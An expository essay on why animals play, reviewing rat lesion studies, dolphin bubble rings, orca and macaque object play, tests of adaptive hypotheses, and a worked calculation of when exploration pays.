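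The prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in controlling thought and action, may even restrain play. Pellis and Iwaniuk report that adult rats without a prefrontal cortex started more play than intact adults. That is hard to explain if this region produces play.

The drive to play seems to lie deeper in the brain and probably involves a dopamine pathway that Pellis and Iwaniuk link to how often rats attack. In Siviy and Panksepp's *Dorsomedial diencephalic involvement in the juvenile play of rats*, damage to one part of the thalamus reduced pinning by 33 per cent, and damage to another part by 73 per cent. But pinning is a poor measure of the desire to play, because the parietal damage reduced it almost as much.

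Young rats don't seem to need much practice before they want to play. In *The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play*, Ikemoto and Panksepp isolated some rats at 15 days old and, from day 24, paired them with others raised in the same way. These rats played as much as rats raised in company, and touched each other's backs more. This favours a goal-first account of play fighting in the individual rat, though it doesn't show why the desire to play evolved.

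The rat experiments count against only part of the case that intelligence produces play. Removing the cortex leaves the cerebellum in place, and the posterior cerebellum was the best single predictor of play time in Kerney and colleagues' primates. The rest of the brain may also develop differently when a newborn loses its cortex, and primates may rely on the cortex more than rats do. Kerney and colleagues say that the cortex does not determine the absolute amount of play. In rats, this is true of playful attacks but not of pins.

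The cortex and play can also affect each other. Pellis, Pellis and Bell argue in *The Function of Play in the Development of the Social Brain* that the cortex changes the content of play as a rat grows up, which gives the juvenile more of certain kinds of experience. Those experiences then alter other areas of the cortex. A rat could therefore have a drive to play that doesn't depend on its cortex and still develop a better cortex by playing.

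### Bees, octopuses and fish

In 2022, Dona and colleagues reported that bumblebees repeatedly rolled small balls without a food reward. Burghardt had already gathered examples from other animals with small brains. Female paper wasps have brief play fights in the months before they compete seriously for territories. Some fish push balls about or balance sticks on their snouts, and one cichlid harassed a larger, clumsier fish in a way that looked like teasing. Two freshwater stingrays will try to keep a sinking ball from each other. Honeybees practise taking off before their first successful flight, though an observer could easily mistake failed takeoffs for practice.

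Octopus play fits the intelligence account quite well, although octopuses may seem like another counterexample because they are molluscs and live mostly alone. They manipulate LEGO blocks and bounce floating balls with jets of water. Mather (2022), in *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*, notes that they have large, complex brains and live in a demanding environment. She also traces a possible history of the jet. Octopuses first moved water through the body to breathe, then used it to swim, and later to move objects and apparently to play. If that history is right, the jet is an exaptation several times over, and finding its later uses required a flexible animal.

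Insects are a stronger test because their brains are tiny. If the bees and wasps are playing, play doesn't require a large brain. It may still require some intelligence, and bees do learn. Mather describes how foraging bees start with short trips near the hive, explore further afield, and then settle into regular routes between flowers. But a little intelligence may not be enough for play. Burghardt points out that most species in these groups have never been recorded playing, and many of them presumably learn too. Some of those species may lack records only because nobody has looked.

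### Whether animals play and how they play

Intelligence explains how flexibly animals play better than it explains why they play at all. Pellis and Iwaniuk arranged mouse-like rodents by the controls they have over play fighting. Hopping mice attack but have no real playful defence. House mice also defend themselves, and prairie voles add moves that help the partners take turns. Syrian hamsters also roll onto their backs far more in play than in adult sexual encounters. Rats do all of this, and their cortex adjusts the play to their age and partner.

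A larger brain might have more room for such controls. Pellis and Iwaniuk therefore propose that larger-brained species play more flexibly, but are not more likely to play. Their early observations suggest that even rats have limited flexibility, since young rats didn't adapt their play to young hamsters. Dogs, by comparison, do adapt their play to people. The ranking covers only a few rodent species, so testing the proposal would require similarly detailed data on many more species.

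Most of this evidence concerns play fighting, and play with objects may have a different source. Pellis and Iwaniuk cite an experiment in which drugs acting on the opioid system changed marmosets' social play but not their play with objects. They also describe captive small-clawed otters that played more with objects before their daily feed and more with each other after it. As feeding time approached, the otters found objects, carried them about, broke up the larger ones and chewed them like prey, but didn't swallow the pieces. This play looks more like a foraging routine than a product of intelligence, though intelligence may have helped the otters find things to do with the objects.

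## What whales, dolphins and macaques do with bubbles, objects and stones

The captive otters' play with objects looked like foraging without a meal at the end. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly explains bubble play in dolphins as a habit left over from fishing. But fishing is only one of many reasons whales and dolphins blow bubbles.

### Where bubble play could come from

A whale or dolphin makes bubbles whenever it breathes out underwater. Moreno and Macgregor (2019), in *Bubble Trails, Bursts, Rings, and More*, sort these bubbles into three main shapes. A trail is a long thin stream, a burst is a sudden cloud, and a ring is a spinning doughnut of air.

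Water pressure is higher at the bottom of a bubble than at the top. If the bubble is more than about two centimetres across, this difference pushes a hole through the middle, and the water rushing through sets the resulting ring spinning. A dolphin could therefore make its first ring by accident, though stable rings may take practice.

Some species do fish with bubbles. Moreno and Macgregor list humpback whales, false killer whales, orcas and two species of dolphin, although their source for the bottlenose dolphin describes a lone animal. For belugas, the encyclopedia cites Delfour and Aulagnier's 1997 study of five animals. According to the summary by Hill, Kahn and colleagues (2011) in *Beluga (Delphinapterus leucas) Bubble Bursts*, the belugas in that study blew bursts mainly while playing alone, and how often they did so varied with the individual and the time of day. These findings don't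 show that the habit began with fishing.

It is unlikely that each dolphin learns to play with bubbles by fishing with them, because the best-studied ring-blowers were born in captivity, where trainers fed them three or four times a day. They might still have inherited a readiness to blow bubbles from ancestors that fished that way, but nobody has tested this.

Moreno and Macgregor suggest an older origin for bubble bursts. Whales descend from even-toed hoofed mammals, and many of their living relatives, such as deer and giraffes, snort when alarmed. Deer also snort at rivals. A snort underwater would produce a bubble burst, and whales and dolphins blow bursts when startled or aggressive. The resemblance hints at a shared origin, but no one has yet mapped snorting onto the family tree to check whether whales inherited it.

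Some bubble trails are more clearly byproducts. In their first month, bottlenose dolphins often release bubbles when they whistle, apparently because they can't yet keep the blowhole sealed as adults can. A young dolphin therefore makes bubbles before it has any use for them, and could discover that they are fun to chase.

It is hard to tell from the setting alone whether a bubble is play. Hill and colleagues recorded 814 bursts by four beluga mothers and their calves in about 33 hours of video. The calves blew 48 per cent of their bursts while alone, and the mothers blew 60 per cent of theirs while swimming in step with their calves. The researchers suggest that the calves were playing and the mothers were warning others off. But a calf alone is not necessarily playing, and only 7 per cent of the mothers' bursts came during social interactions, when we would expect most warnings.

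### Whether dolphins care how good their rings are

McCowan, Marino and colleagues (2000), in *Bubble Ring Play of Bottlenose Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)*, studied four male dolphins aged three to eight at a marine park in California. In 30 hours of observation, the dolphins blew rings on 181 occasions. On 30 of these, they blew a second ring within five seconds of the first, and sometimes the two merged into a larger one. The observers gave them no food before, during or right after a session.

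An observer rated each first ring before the dolphin had blown a second. An excellent ring was complete and tight. The raw counts, without the nine occasions that lack a rating, show how often a second ring followed:

| Dolphin | After an excellent ring | After a poorer ring |
|---|---|---|
| **Avalon** | 9 of 37 | 4 of 62 |
| **Brisbee** | 8 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| **Liberty** | 1 of 8 | 0 of 12 |
| **Norman** | 6 of 8 | 0 of 23 |
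| **All four** | 24 of 65 (37%) | 5 of 107 (5%) |

The difference was in the same direction in all four dolphins, though Liberty blew a second ring only once. After allowing for differences between the dolphins, McCowan and colleagues estimated that the odds of a second ring were about eight times higher after an excellent first ring. They took this as evidence that dolphins monitor the quality of their rings.

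They also proposed that monitoring ring quality is useful because a second ring is more likely to catch and join a good first ring. They report odds of joining about 22 times higher after an excellent ring, but this figure is probably much too high. The printed degrees of freedom imply that the calculation covered all 172 rated occasions, most of which had no second ring. The raw data list only 12 joins. If 11 of them followed excellent rings, the odds ratio across all 172 occasions would be 21.6, almost exactly the reported figure. Among the double rings alone, it would be about 3.4, based on 11 joins out of 24 after excellent rings and one out of five after other rings. These are too few cases to show that quality affects joining.

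The dolphins' preference for blowing a second ring after a good first one doesn't depend on that calculation, but it may not show that they monitor their rings. A dolphin that has plenty of air or is concentrating may blow a better first ring and also be readier to blow another. An experimenter could test this by spoiling some of the good rings with a jet of water. A dolphin that monitors its rings should then be less likely to blow a second.

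The dolphins also usually went to the bottom of the pool before blowing rings. Of the 168 occasions with a recorded depth, 132 were near the bottom and only three near the surface. Other kinds of bubble play were much less concentrated near the bottom, and McCowan and colleagues see this as low-level planning. It may be, but a bubble released near the surface has little time to open into a ring, so observers would record few rings there even if dolphins tried equally hard at every depth. A dolphin could also learn, without any foresight, that going down works. McCowan and colleagues accept that their results can't distinguish learned associations from an understanding of how rings behave.

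Marino, Connor and colleagues (2007), in *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*, cite dolphins' monitoring of bubble rings as evidence that they are aware of their own behaviour. But a dolphin can judge a ring just by looking at it, without being aware of its own behaviour.

The case that rings are a goal is stronger than the case for planning or self-knowledge. The dolphins manipulated nearly nine in ten rings, mostly by biting them, and two of the dolphins also used currents to tip rings on their side or flip them over. Dolphins also make rings in more than one way. Pace (2000) studied two captive calves that made them with their tail flukes, while Orinoco river dolphins make them by releasing air from the mouth. Pursuing a goal involves varying the means, but these are different animals with different habits. Seeing one dolphin change its method because the first had stopped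 working would be more convincing.

Young dolphins seem to want bubble rings before they can make good ones. McCowan and colleagues describe an infant that watched the juveniles through a gate and then practised blowing rings on its own side. The infant may have come to value rings by seeing other dolphins make them, whereas on the behaviour-first account it should have blown rings first and valued them later. Even if the first dolphin to blow rings discovered how by accident, later dolphins need not have.

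### How games start and get harder

*Beluga (Delphinapterus leucas) Novel Bubble Helix Play Behavior* (Jones and Kuczaj, 2014) is a rare record of a new game, played by belugas at the Shedd Aquarium in Chicago. A whale released a burst of bubbles near the bottom, flipped over quickly and drew a fin through the water. The bubbles merged into a long corkscrew. The whale then floated up, watched the corkscrew rise and often popped it.

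About 19 hours of video from the summer of 2013 show three whales making 186 corkscrews in two consecutive days. A calf called Kimalu watched his older brother and an unrelated female, and copied parts of the routine. He tried it twice more a month later, when no other whale was playing the game, so he was not just joining in with others.

Jones and Kuczaj suspect that a whale made the first corkscrew by accident, found it interesting and tried to make another. The psychologist Jean Piaget saw similar behaviour in human infants and called it a secondary circular reaction. Jones and Kuczaj's explanation is a small example of the behaviour-first account. It is plausible, but nobody saw the first corkscrew, and the whales were already skilled when the cameras recorded them.

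Stan Kuczaj and his colleagues also argued that dolphins keep their games interesting by making them harder. They described a captive calf that blew bubbles and tried to bite each one before it reached the surface. As she improved, she released the bubbles closer to the surface, which gave her less time. She then added a fast spin and kept trying until she could catch almost all of the bubbles, rather than making the game easy again by releasing only two or three.

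The calf's behaviour is good evidence of a goal, because she changed the task after mastering it and persisted when she failed. It also suggests that she valued the challenge more than the bubbles, since she could have had plenty of easy ones. The evidence from the belugas is weaker. Jones and Kuczaj suggest that the whales varied how they popped the corkscrews to keep the game challenging. Hitting them with the flukes did require a forward flip, but the whales used their mouths far more often. To show that the whales wanted a challenge, researchers would need to find that the harder methods became more common as the whales mastered the easier ones.

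Kuczaj thought play might have evolved because it makes animals more flexible. The calf's determination is not evidence for this evolutionary claim.

### Rings in the wild

Reports of bubble-ring play come mainly from captivity. Captive animals have the food, safety and time that surplus resource theory requires for play, and they may also be bored. But they are much easier to watch underwater, so the scarcity of wild reports may be poor evidence of how often wild dolphins play with rings.

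Researchers have seen wild spotted dolphins make bubble rings during fights, along with squawking, charging and hitting each other on the head with their tails. The rings might be signals that help a male intimidate a rival, or a side effect of forceful breathing in an excited animal. Moreno and Macgregor found no study that settles this. No one knows whether dolphins first used rings as toys or as threats.

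The fishing explanation fits humpback whales best, because they already use bubbles skillfully, trapping prey inside spiral bubble curtains. *Solitary humpback whales manufacture bubble-nets as tools to increase prey intake* reports 321 such nets made by five tagged whales, with a full net taking 80 seconds on average. A whale with that much control over its breath could easily find other uses for its bubbles.

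In 2025 Fred Sharpe, Jodi Frediani and their colleagues published a collection of observations of humpback whales blowing bubble rings. According to Scientific American's *Humpback Whales Are Blowing ‘Bubble Rings’ at Boats*, they found 12 episodes in which 11 whales produced 39 rings. A whale called Thorn blew 11 of the rings within ten minutes in 1988. Some whales swam through their rings or poked their heads up through the middle.

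According to Frediani's announcement on the marine mammal mailing list MARMAM (2025), the team looked for signs of feeding, such as prey and open mouths, and of aggression, such as slashing tails and charges. They also considered whether the whales were investigating people.

In nine of the 12 episodes, the whale approached the observers before blowing rings. Sharpe suggests that the rings may be a signal to people, and KQED's *Humpback whales blow bubble smoke rings to communicate with humans* states this as fact. But people mostly film whales that come close to them, so films would show many friendly approaches even if the rings had nothing to do with people. Susan Parks, a biologist outside the team, told Scientific American that the sample was too small for certainty and that two of the observations came from planes. To test Sharpe's idea, researchers would need to know how often whales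 approach boats without blowing rings, and how often they blow rings when no boat is near.

### Orcas with salmon and rudders

Whales also play with things they haven't made. In the summer of 1987, a female orca around Puget Sound, on the Pacific coast of North America, began carrying a dead salmon on her head. Whitehead, Rendell and colleagues reported in 2004 that whales in her pod and two neighbouring pods began doing the same over the next five or six weeks. They did it a few times the following summer and then stopped. A photograph of an orca with a salmon on its head in autumn 2024 led to headlines about the habit's return, but one photograph isn't enough to show that the habit is spreading.

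No one has found a use for the salmon hats, but the behaviour probably grew out of handling food, since these orcas eat salmon and often carry it. The first whale might have kept hold of a leftover fish because it wasn't hungry. Copying better explains why the habit then spread through three pods within weeks and vanished. Marino and colleagues note that orca populations in the region differ culturally in how they play.

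Since 2020, orcas off Spain and Portugal have pushed, rammed and bitten the rudders of hundreds of vessels, mostly sailing boats, and have sunk several. The population has fewer than 40 members. Only some of them take part, and many of those that do are young. They often leave once the rudder breaks.

Observers agree on most of that, but not on why the orcas do it. One suggestion is that a boat injured an adult female, White Gladis, and that she began to attack boats and others copied her. No one witnessed such an injury, and the idea does little to explain why uninjured young whales find rudders so attractive. Another suggestion is that the orcas are practising to hunt bluefin tuna, which are large, fast and dangerous. A third is that they are playing with something that moves and resists when they push it.

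Specialists convened by the International Whaling Commission met in Madrid in February 2024 to assess these explanations. They concluded that the orcas were not being aggressive and that play or a passing fad was the most likely explanation. They based this judgement on how the whales behave around boats and on earlier fads, not on an experiment. They also noted that bluefin tuna had recovered, which may have left the orcas with more free time. If spare time matters, encounters should rise and fall with the supply of tuna, once researchers adjust for the number of boats at sea.

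Orcas that push rudders could be both playing and practicing for hunting, like a kitten that stalks a ball. But the practice explanation needs evidence that pushing rudders makes them better hunters. The habit has no known benefit, and it may put a tiny population at risk from frightened or angry sailors.

### Macaques and stones

Stone handling in macaques has lasted much longer than the orcas' fads, and researchers saw it near its start. In December 1979, Michael Huffman watched a three-year-old female Japanese macaque at Arashiyama, near Kyoto, stack flat stones and knock them down. When he returned in 1983, stone handling had become a daily activity in the troop. The monkeys piled, scattered, rolled and carried stones, and rubbed them together.

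Stone handling spread first among young macaques who played together, and later from mothers to their infants. Monkeys who were over five when it began never took it up. Infants whose mothers handled stones a lot started earlier, which suggests that seeing stones handled, or living among piles of handled stones, helps infants start. Huffman described the habit in 1984 as non-adaptive because the monkeys gained nothing obvious from it.

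Feeding by people seems to have been important to stone handling. Jean-Baptiste Leca, Noëlle Gunst and Huffman compared ten troops of Japanese macaques and reported in 2008 that stone handling was more frequent around feeding times in troops that people fed several times a day. One likely reason is that monkeys that don't have to search for food have time to spare, as surplus resource theory would predict. Another is that picking up scattered grain may set off foraging movements that carry over to the stones.

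Monkeys handle stones mostly around feeding times, and they rub and roll them in a similar way to food. Both observations fit the second explanation better than spare time alone, since monkeys with nothing else to do should handle stones at any time of day. But feeding also brings the troop together on open ground, where there are stones to pick up and other monkeys to copy. Researchers could help separate these influences by scattering food on ground without stones and leaving stones where there is no food.

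The monkeys now seem to handle stones for its own sake. They collect stones, carry them to another spot and keep handling them without getting any food. Many continue as adults, long after most macaques have given up other play. Charmalie Nahallage and Huffman proposed in 2007 that the benefits change with age, with stone handling helping the young develop motor skills and perhaps slowing mental decline in the old. The young do handle stones more vigorously and the old for longer at a time, but this doesn't show that either group benefits. To find out, researchers would have to compare the later abilities of monkeys who handled stones a lot with those of similar monkeys who didn't.

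There is better evidence that macaques have put the habit to other uses. In a captive troop of Japanese macaques at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, some monkeys throw stones when they are agitated, for example by an alarm or a disturbance in the troop. Leca and colleagues suggested in 2008 that throwing makes their displays more impressive. The monkeys don't seem to aim, as they would if they were hunting or fighting with the stones, but a display may work even if the stones hit nothing.

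Long-tailed macaques in Ubud, Bali, also handle stones, and people feed them too. Some tap or rub stones against their genitals. In 2022, Camilla Cenni and colleagues tested whether this was masturbation and found that males did it for longer when they had erections. The evidence for females was less clear. For males at least, stone handling, which normally brings no outside reward, appears to have become a way to get sexual pleasure.

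Using stones this way fits Leca and Gunst's argument that object play is a good source of exaptations. But it doesn't show that stone handling has gained a function, because nobody has found that monkeys who use stones this way leave more offspring.

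## Evidence that play and exploration serve a purpose of their own

Many biologists would expect stone handling to benefit macaques, although nobody has found that it does. Play uses energy and exposes young animals to danger, and selection tends to remove habits that only do harm. In *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, a study of wild orangutans, Kunz, Falkner and colleagues (2024) likewise expect play to be an adaptation rather than a byproduct, because it occurs in most vertebrates despite its drawbacks.

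"Most vertebrates" may be an overstatement, since Sergio Pellis told Knowable Magazine that play is somewhat rare among animals. But play doesn't have to be universal for the argument to hold, as long as it persists where it has drawbacks.

### The argument from cost

The argument works only if play reduces survival or reproduction, animals inherit differences in how much they play, and selection can reduce play without also removing something more valuable. If so, animals that still play must get a benefit that makes up for the harm.

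The zoologist Lynda Sharpe, who spent years studying meerkats, reports in her blog post *So you think you know why animals play* (2011) that young mammals spend about 3 to 8 per cent of their time playing. Play uses 2 to 3 per cent of the daily energy budget in rats, 2 per cent in pronghorns and 4 to 9 per cent in cats. Pronghorn fawns would have been 7 per cent larger at weaning if they had put the energy they spent on play into growth. A young animal uses much of its energy just to stay alive, so a small share of the total can be a large share of what is left for growth.

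Sharpe reports in *Meerkats At Play* (Natural History, 2007) that meerkat pups bigger than their siblings later become more efficient foragers and are more likely to become dominant and breed. Webber and Lee write in *Play in Elephants* (2020) that play can spread disease among chimpanzees.

According to Sharpe, the seal pups in Harcourt's observations spent only about 6 per cent of their time playing. Since 22 of the 26 pups that died were caught during play, a pup was about 86 times as likely to be caught in a minute of play as in a minute of anything else. Some of this risk probably comes from where pups play. If they play mostly in the water, their risk should be compared with that of pups in the same water that are not playing.

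There is also evidence that animals inherit playfulness. Sharpe notes that researchers have bred a highly playful strain of house mice. Selection can therefore make a species play more.

The argument is weakest in assuming that selection can reduce play without losing anything else, since play may share genes with intelligence. The drawbacks of play may also be smaller than they look, because animals play most when they have energy to spare. In *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats* (Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues, 2002), wild meerkats given extra food for 48 weeks played more than twice as much as controls. The researchers established that the extra energy contributed to this, not just the time saved on foraging. They concluded that play has drawbacks for young meerkats and so "must be adaptive". But surplus resource theory predicts the same result, and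 the energy used in play should matter less to a well-fed pup than to a hungry one.

Even if the argument from cost is sound, it doesn't identify the benefit. Biologists have proposed more than 30.

### Practice for adult life

Groos's idea that young animals play to practise the skills they will need as adults fits the way they play. Lion cubs stalk and pounce, and antelope fawns gallop and leap. In species whose males fight over females, young males play-fight much more than their sisters. But play that began as a byproduct would also consist of the species' usual movements, so a better test is whether animals that play more become more skilled.

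In *Effects of the mother, object play, and adult experience on predation*, Caro (1980) found that kittens raised with toys did not hunt better as adults. In his thesis, however, he found that cats caught prey better if they had met real prey as kittens, and that they specialised in the type they had met. Having their mother present when they met prey also helped.

Caro's experiment tested only the effect of toys, because a kitten without toys can still pounce on its littermates. Sharpe's Scientific American article *So You Think You Know Why Animals Play* describes an older experiment that went further by fitting kittens with goggles that distorted their vision so that they couldn't see to play. These kittens also grew up to catch mice as well as others did. Similarly, young grasshopper mice that played more did not become better at catching crickets.

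Sharpe's own study examined whether play fighting helps meerkats win serious fights later. Meerkats are a good species for this question because a group's dominant pair produces about 80 per cent of its pups, so a meerkat of either sex usually has to win dominance to breed, often by serious fighting. Sharpe followed 45 wild pups from eight litters, each in a different group, and drew coloured rings on their tails to tell them apart. Sharpe (2005), *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, reports that the winners had played no more often when young than the littermates they defeated, and had been no more successful in play fights.

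Zoo otters that "juggle" stones offer a way to test whether playing with objects improves dexterity. In *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*, Allison, Reed and colleagues (2020) watched 50 captive otters at three sites in Britain, recording what each was doing every three minutes for about 12 hours in total. Forty-four were Asian small-clawed otters, which pick crabs and shellfish out of their shells, and six were smooth-coated otters, which mainly eat fish. The researchers expected frequent jugglers to be better at extracting food, at least in the small-clawed species.

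Researchers gave otters minced meat inside three objects: medicine bottles with screw tops, tennis balls with a hole in them, and pairs of Duplo bricks. The small-clawed otters solved 59 of 88 puzzles and the smooth-coated otters solved six of 17. Juggling frequency did not predict whether an otter solved a puzzle (p = 0.77) or how long it took (p = 0.92). Frequent jugglers spent more time handling the puzzles overall, perhaps because they liked handling things. Some smooth-coated otters broke a puzzle open and went on playing with it instead of eating the meat.

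Allison and colleagues warn against rejecting the practice hypothesis on this evidence. Many of the older otters had arthritis, which could have hidden any benefit from juggling, and an otter with nimble paws might still not understand how a bottle opens. Mussels or clams would test the hypothesis more fairly than Duplo.

Their results on hunger give some support to a different explanation, that juggling is misdirected foraging. Outdoors, otters juggled about one and a half times as often when hungry as when recently fed, after the researchers adjusted for the number of observations. But a camera in one den recorded juggling at almost the same rate when the otters were hungry (17 of 383 clips) as when they were full (8 of 173).

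Evidence that children learn skills by pretending is also weak. In 2013, Angeline Lillard and colleagues reviewed studies of pretend play and found no consistent benefit for problem-solving, creativity, intelligence or social skills.

### Social bonds

Playing together might make animals less aggressive toward each other or more loyal to their group. Sharpe thought meerkats were likely to show these effects because they depend on one another to survive but descend from solitary ancestors.

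She measured aggression by the fights that break out when pups aged four to ten weeks compete to stand next to an adult handing out food. She followed one pup at a time and recorded what happened whenever another came within a metre. Pups that played a lot were just as aggressive as those that didn't, and favourite playmates attacked each other as often as other pairs did. Pups were no more peaceful in the ten minutes after a game. One pup, Mimi, played twice as much as her shy littermate Elf and started just as many fights.

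Sharpe then measured commitment to the group by recording how often each meerkat babysat, fed pups, kept watch and cleared burrows, and when it left home. How much a meerkat played predicted none of these. In one group, Bandit had played relatively little but was the most dedicated babysitter and stayed until he was three, while the playful Goblin left at 11 months. Meerkats that left with a companion of the same sex were no more likely to choose a favourite playmate. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, studies of wallabies, rats and monkeys have also found no link between time spent playing and lower aggression or greater cohesion.

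Results from pigs are slightly more favourable. In *Play fighting social networks do not predict injuries from later aggression*, pigs that had play-fought with many partners had fewer skin wounds after a staged contest with one opponent. But the researchers tested several measures of a pig's place in the play network at three different times, and only this result was statistically significant. With so many comparisons, one significant result could easily have occurred by chance.

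### Training for the unexpected

Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff proposed in 2001 that play prepares mammals for surprises. An animal that often loses its balance or gets knocked over in play should learn to recover quickly and not to panic. This would explain why animals seem to make play harder for themselves. The Psychonomic Society's *The Engine of Play* describes play fights in which an animal that has pinned its partner may climb onto it with all four paws, making itself easy to topple. Large elephants lie down or kneel to play with small ones.

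An animal that gives up an advantage during play may just be keeping the game going, since a partner that always loses may stop playing. Stronger evidence would be that playful animals cope better with surprises. There is some evidence of this in Belding's ground squirrels, which play-fight for about three weeks when young. Those that play more balance better on a horizontal stick, but the practice hypothesis would also predict this if they need good balance as adults.

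The hypothesis could explain why playful kittens and meerkats don't become better hunters or fighters, because hunting and fighting may not test what play trains. It explains the otter results less well, since the puzzles were new to the otters. But the puzzles may not test what play trains either, because opening a bottle at leisure is very different from being knocked off your feet.

### Whether play helps or healthy animals play more

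Playful ground squirrels also rear more young in their first breeding season. Feral foals that play more are more likely to reach their first birthday. Elissa Cameron and colleagues argued in 2008 that foals play more when their mothers invest more in them, and that this play improves their condition. But extra milk may both improve a foal's condition and make it play more. The meerkat feeding experiment shows that food can increase play, so food alone may explain a link between play and survival.

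The best field evidence comes from brown bears. Robert and Johanna Fagen reported in 2009 that cubs that played more were more likely to survive to independence, even after allowing for food supply and the condition of the cub and its mother. Good condition is therefore less likely to explain the result, but it can't be ruled out because condition is hard to measure.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all cubs are in good condition, and 80 per cent of these survive, compared with 40 per cent of cubs in poor condition. Suppose also that play has no effect on survival, but three-quarters of the cubs in good condition are playful and only a quarter of those in poor condition are. Then 70 per cent of playful cubs survive, compared with 50 per cent of the cubs that aren't playful. If researchers compare only cubs in the same condition, this difference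 disappears. But if they misjudge the condition of one cub in five, a difference of 14 percentage points remains.

Elephant calves that play more live longer, but Webber and Lee see play as a sign of some other quality in the calf. They note that calves that play less also grow more slowly.

To separate the effects of play from those of physical condition, researchers would have to change how much animals play while keeping their food, health and company the same. They couldn't do this by feeding the animals more, because the extra food could improve survival directly. Such experiments are very difficult in the wild, so the strongest evidence comes from the laboratory.

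### Rats that grow up without play

Rats deprived of play when young handle tense encounters badly as adults, either lashing out or fleeing to a corner. Rearing a rat alone also deprives it of other things, such as warmth and touch, so researchers have reared rats with companions drugged to stop them from playing. These rats have similar problems. Isolated rats that get just one hour of play a day grow up normal.

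Together, these results make it likely that play itself is what matters. They aren't conclusive, because a drugged rat differs from a normal companion in more than its play, and an hour of play also includes ordinary contact. Sharpe wrote in 2007 that experimenters couldn't stop young mammals from playing without disrupting their lives too much to interpret the results. By 2011 she considered the rat experiments the most compelling evidence that play has a benefit.

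Pellis told Knowable Magazine that rats without playmates also have a less developed prefrontal cortex, poorer short-term memory and less control over their impulses. They are worse at fighting, mating and coping with unfamiliar places. These varied problems fit the idea that play trains animals for the unexpected better than the idea that it is practice for any one skill. Sharpe favours the related idea that the excitement of play tunes the body's response to stress. Play activates some of the same chemical pathways as stress, and young animals that experience some stress recover from it faster as adults.

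Sharpe's most playful meerkats gained nothing measurable, which is surprising if play matters so much to rats. A possible explanation from Pellis is that a rat needs only a little play for its prefrontal cortex to develop fully, and that any more is just fun. All of Sharpe's meerkats played, so they may all have had enough. In that case, comparing more playful animals with less playful ones would show no benefit even in a species that needs to play.

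If Pellis is right, selection could maintain the first few hours of play for their effect on the brain, while the rest is a byproduct of a drive that doesn't switch off. It would then be harder to explain why the most playful bears and squirrels do best, unless animals in good condition both play more and do better, or those species need more play than rats.

### From present benefits to origins

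Even if play helps ground squirrels rear more young today, it may not have benefited the first squirrels that played. The harm to rats deprived of play doesn't show how play began either, because their brains may have come to depend on play that was already common for another reason.

Failing to find one particular function for play is also weak evidence that play is a byproduct. By a standard power calculation, a study of 45 independent animals has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4, but would miss a correlation of 0.2 about three times in four. Sharpe's study was probably less sensitive, because pups from the same litter aren't fully independent. Over thousands of generations, selection can favour a behaviour whose benefits are much too small for such a study to detect.

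Sharpe's results are strong evidence against large benefits of play for fighting skill or group loyalty in meerkats. She argues that play is unlikely to improve either one in any mammal, because both are so valuable to meerkats that play would improve them in meerkats if it could do so at all. But play has evolved differently in different lineages, and a rat may well get something from play fighting that a meerkat doesn't.

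She ends her thesis by suggesting that play most likely serves to promote growth of the cerebral cortex. Gould and Lewontin's complaint about replacing one failed function with another doesn't quite apply to her, because she has independent evidence from rats. But someone who goes through all 30 proposed functions, trying the next whenever one fails, will never have to conclude that play is a byproduct.

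### Exploring for information

Exploration has a more obvious use than play, because what an animal learns can help it find food. A simple calculation shows when exploring is worthwhile. Suppose an animal knows a patch that yields 5 units of food a day. Another patch, which it has never visited, yields 10 a day with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The animal can find out which in one visit, and neither patch changes.

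The unknown patch yields 3 units a day on average, so visiting it costs the animal 5 − 3 = 2 units in expectation. But if the patch turns out to be good, the animal can return to it and get 5 extra units every day. If it is bad, the animal goes back to the old patch and loses nothing more. The visit therefore brings an average gain of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units on each later day. After n more days, the expected net gain is:

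1.5n − 2

This is −0.5 if one day remains after the visit, and +1 if two days remain. The expected totals are:

| Days in total, including the visit | Food from staying at the known patch | Food from trying the unknown patch first |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5 | 3 |
| **2** | 10 | 9.5 |
| **3** | 15 | 16 |
| **10** | 50 | 61.5 |

An animal that wants only food should therefore explore, even without curiosity, if it has enough time left to use what it learns. It should also stop after one visit, because it then knows everything about the patch. If patches sometimes changed, it should check again occasionally, but it still shouldn't keep investigating something it can learn nothing more from.

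An animal with less time left should also explore less. Rock juggling in otters doesn't follow this pattern. Allison and colleagues found that otters over 11 years old juggled a median of 19.5 times, compared with 5 for younger ones. The older otters all lived at the same park and had no pups, so age may not be the reason, but they were unlikely to be juggling to learn about stones for future use.

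Human infants seem to explore to find things out. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experiment in which 11-month-olds saw a toy apparently pass through a wall or float in the air. Infants who saw it pass through the wall tended to bang it, and those who saw it float tended to drop it. A general interest in surprising toys would not explain why they chose actions that suited what they had seen.

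Few animals are likely to calculate the value of a visit as in the example. Selection could instead have given them a liking for new things, which would lead them to explore about the right amount in the places where they evolved. That liking could also lead them to explore where there is nothing useful to find. Leca suggests that play is a byproduct of this need to explore, and that it appears in animals with enough brain power, time and resources. Howler monkeys, for example, seem clever enough to play, but they spend so long digesting their high-fibre food that they rarely do, whereas fruit-eating spider monkeys play much more.

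If Leca is right, exploration is an adaptation and play is its side effect. This would explain why a young macaque picks up its first stone, but not why it still handles stones years later, when they are no longer new.

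## How an activity comes to be pursued as a goal

In 1918 the American psychologist Robert Woodworth proposed that practising an activity can give someone a new motive for doing it. If this also happens in monkeys, it could explain why old macaques still handle stones. Psychologists have since suggested several explanations of how practice could create a motive, and these explanations make different predictions.

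### Woodworth's mechanisms and drives

In *Dynamic Psychology*, Woodworth (1918) asked two kinds of question about a baseball pitcher: how he judges the distance and coordinates his throw, and why he pitches at all and tries harder against some batters than others. Woodworth called whatever does the judging and coordinating a mechanism, and the answer to the "why" questions a drive.

Woodworth thought a drive was just a mechanism that is already active and can set off others. A hunting dog that has noticed prey is ready to eat it but has to catch it first. If the dog loses the trail, it searches for the scent instead of giving up, so something inside it must be keeping it searching. Woodworth thought this was the half-aroused mechanism for eating. He then argued that almost any activity more complex than a reflex can keep itself going once it has started.

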